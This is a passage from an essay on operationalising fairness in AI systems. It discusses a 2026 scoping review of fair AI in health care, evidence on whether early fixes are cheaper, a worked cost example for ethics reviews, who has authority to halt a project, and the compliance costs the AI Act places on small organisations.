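The newest overview for health care is *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare* (Rebocho, Silva Marques and colleagues, 2026), a scoping review, which maps the literature on a subject without pooling its results. It covers 66 documents, 55 from research databases and 11 from regulators and other official bodies. Of these, 23 dealt with fairness measures, 20 with continuous monitoring, 17 with audits, 17 with governance and 8 with representative data, with some documents counted under more than one theme. The choice of what to predict is not one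 of the five themes.

Rebocho and colleagues recommend work at every stage, including expert committees to review datasets, fairness metrics during development and regular audits after launch. They found no formal rules on how often audits should take place. They didn't assess the quality of the studies they reviewed, and they say their recommendations still need validation in real health-care settings. Although the review is good evidence that experts agree on doing ethics work throughout a project, it provides only weak evidence that this makes systems fairer.

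A stronger test would randomly assign similar projects to a lifecycle method or a final check and follow the people the models were used to judge. That would be expensive, but hospital systems that build many models could try it on a small scale. Black and colleagues found that even datasheets, the well-known forms on which a dataset's makers record how they collected it, had received only preliminary evaluations, and none of these took place in a real model-building project.

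### Is early correction cheaper?

Supporters of early checks often say that these checks save money. Shome and colleagues call testing the data "cheap", but they measured correlations and did not measure costs.

The claim that problems are harder to fix later comes from software engineering. Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* reported that in large projects, fixing a fault after delivery could cost up to 100 times as much as fixing it while writing the requirements. The ratio was much lower for small projects. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2017), Tim Menzies and colleagues studied 171 more recent projects and found that later fixes did not take consistently or substantially more effort. Modern tools may have made late changes easier, so Boehm's ratio is a poor guide to current projects.

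No comparable cost data seem to exist for fairness. The earlier cases suggest that changing a model can be cheap even very late, as with the kidney formula, but that undoing its effects can be more expensive. After the formula changed, transplant programmes had to search old records. Patients also suffered harms that never appeared in a developer's accounts, such as extra years on dialysis. A company that counts only its own spending could therefore correctly conclude that waiting is cheaper.

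An early review also costs money on projects that never go into use. Suppose it costs €2,000 per project, 30% of projects go into use, 20% of those have a serious fault, and the review catches half of these faults. The review then prevents a late repair in 3% of projects, so each prevented repair must save about €67,000 for the review to pay for itself. If a €200 discussion worked equally well, each prevented repair would have to save only about €6,700. These figures are invented, and a company would need to collect its own. In this example, it makes sense to start with short discussions and save expensive reviews for projects that are likely to launch.

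### Who can stop a project

With any of these methods, a team can produce an excellent record of a project that should never have gone ahead. Amsterdam's Participation Council asked the city to stop Smart Check, but the city continued. An assurance case at least gives critics a specific claim to dispute, but it doesn't oblige anyone to answer them. The last row of the hospital's table therefore names a person who can switch the model off, and that person should also be able to refuse to launch it.

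An outside regulator can provide this power. Rebocho and colleagues explain that the AI Act will let national authorities inspect a system's data and code and order corrections. New York's experience suggests that such powers achieve little if the authority can't find the offenders. Rebocho and colleagues also cite a survey by the World Health Organization in which only 54% of countries in its European region had an agency that assesses and approves AI for health care, and fewer had one that monitors such systems after deployment.

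Embedded ethicists could come to see a delay as the developers do, because they spend months with them and may depend on the same budget. Evidence on how often this happens is hard to get, partly because the people who write about embedding have often done it themselves. For example, Cano Abadía and Goisauf studied a project they worked on.

But an outside reviewer who visited CarCorp twice a year would probably have missed the afternoon when the credit score of 500 became the target. A sensible compromise is for the ethicist to attend the team's ordinary meetings but report to someone whose budget and reputation don't depend on the launch. Someone from outside should also occasionally review the ethicist's conclusions.

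Cost is the most serious objection for small organisations. Rebocho and colleagues cite an estimate that certification under the AI Act, which covers much more than fairness, adds 10% to 14% to development costs, or €50,000 to €70,000 on a €500,000 project. The 2026 amendments let smaller companies simplify their technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size, but they must still provide the same level of protection. This condition matters because the possible harm depends on how many people a model is used on, and a company with five employees could sell its model for predicting missed appointments to 50 hospitals.

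A small hospital could share an ethicist with a university or adapt another hospital's assurance case, a use Kaas and colleagues had in mind. Some of the most valuable work also takes little staff time. At five minutes per record, a clerk could check 300 "missed" appointments against the phone logs in less than four working days.
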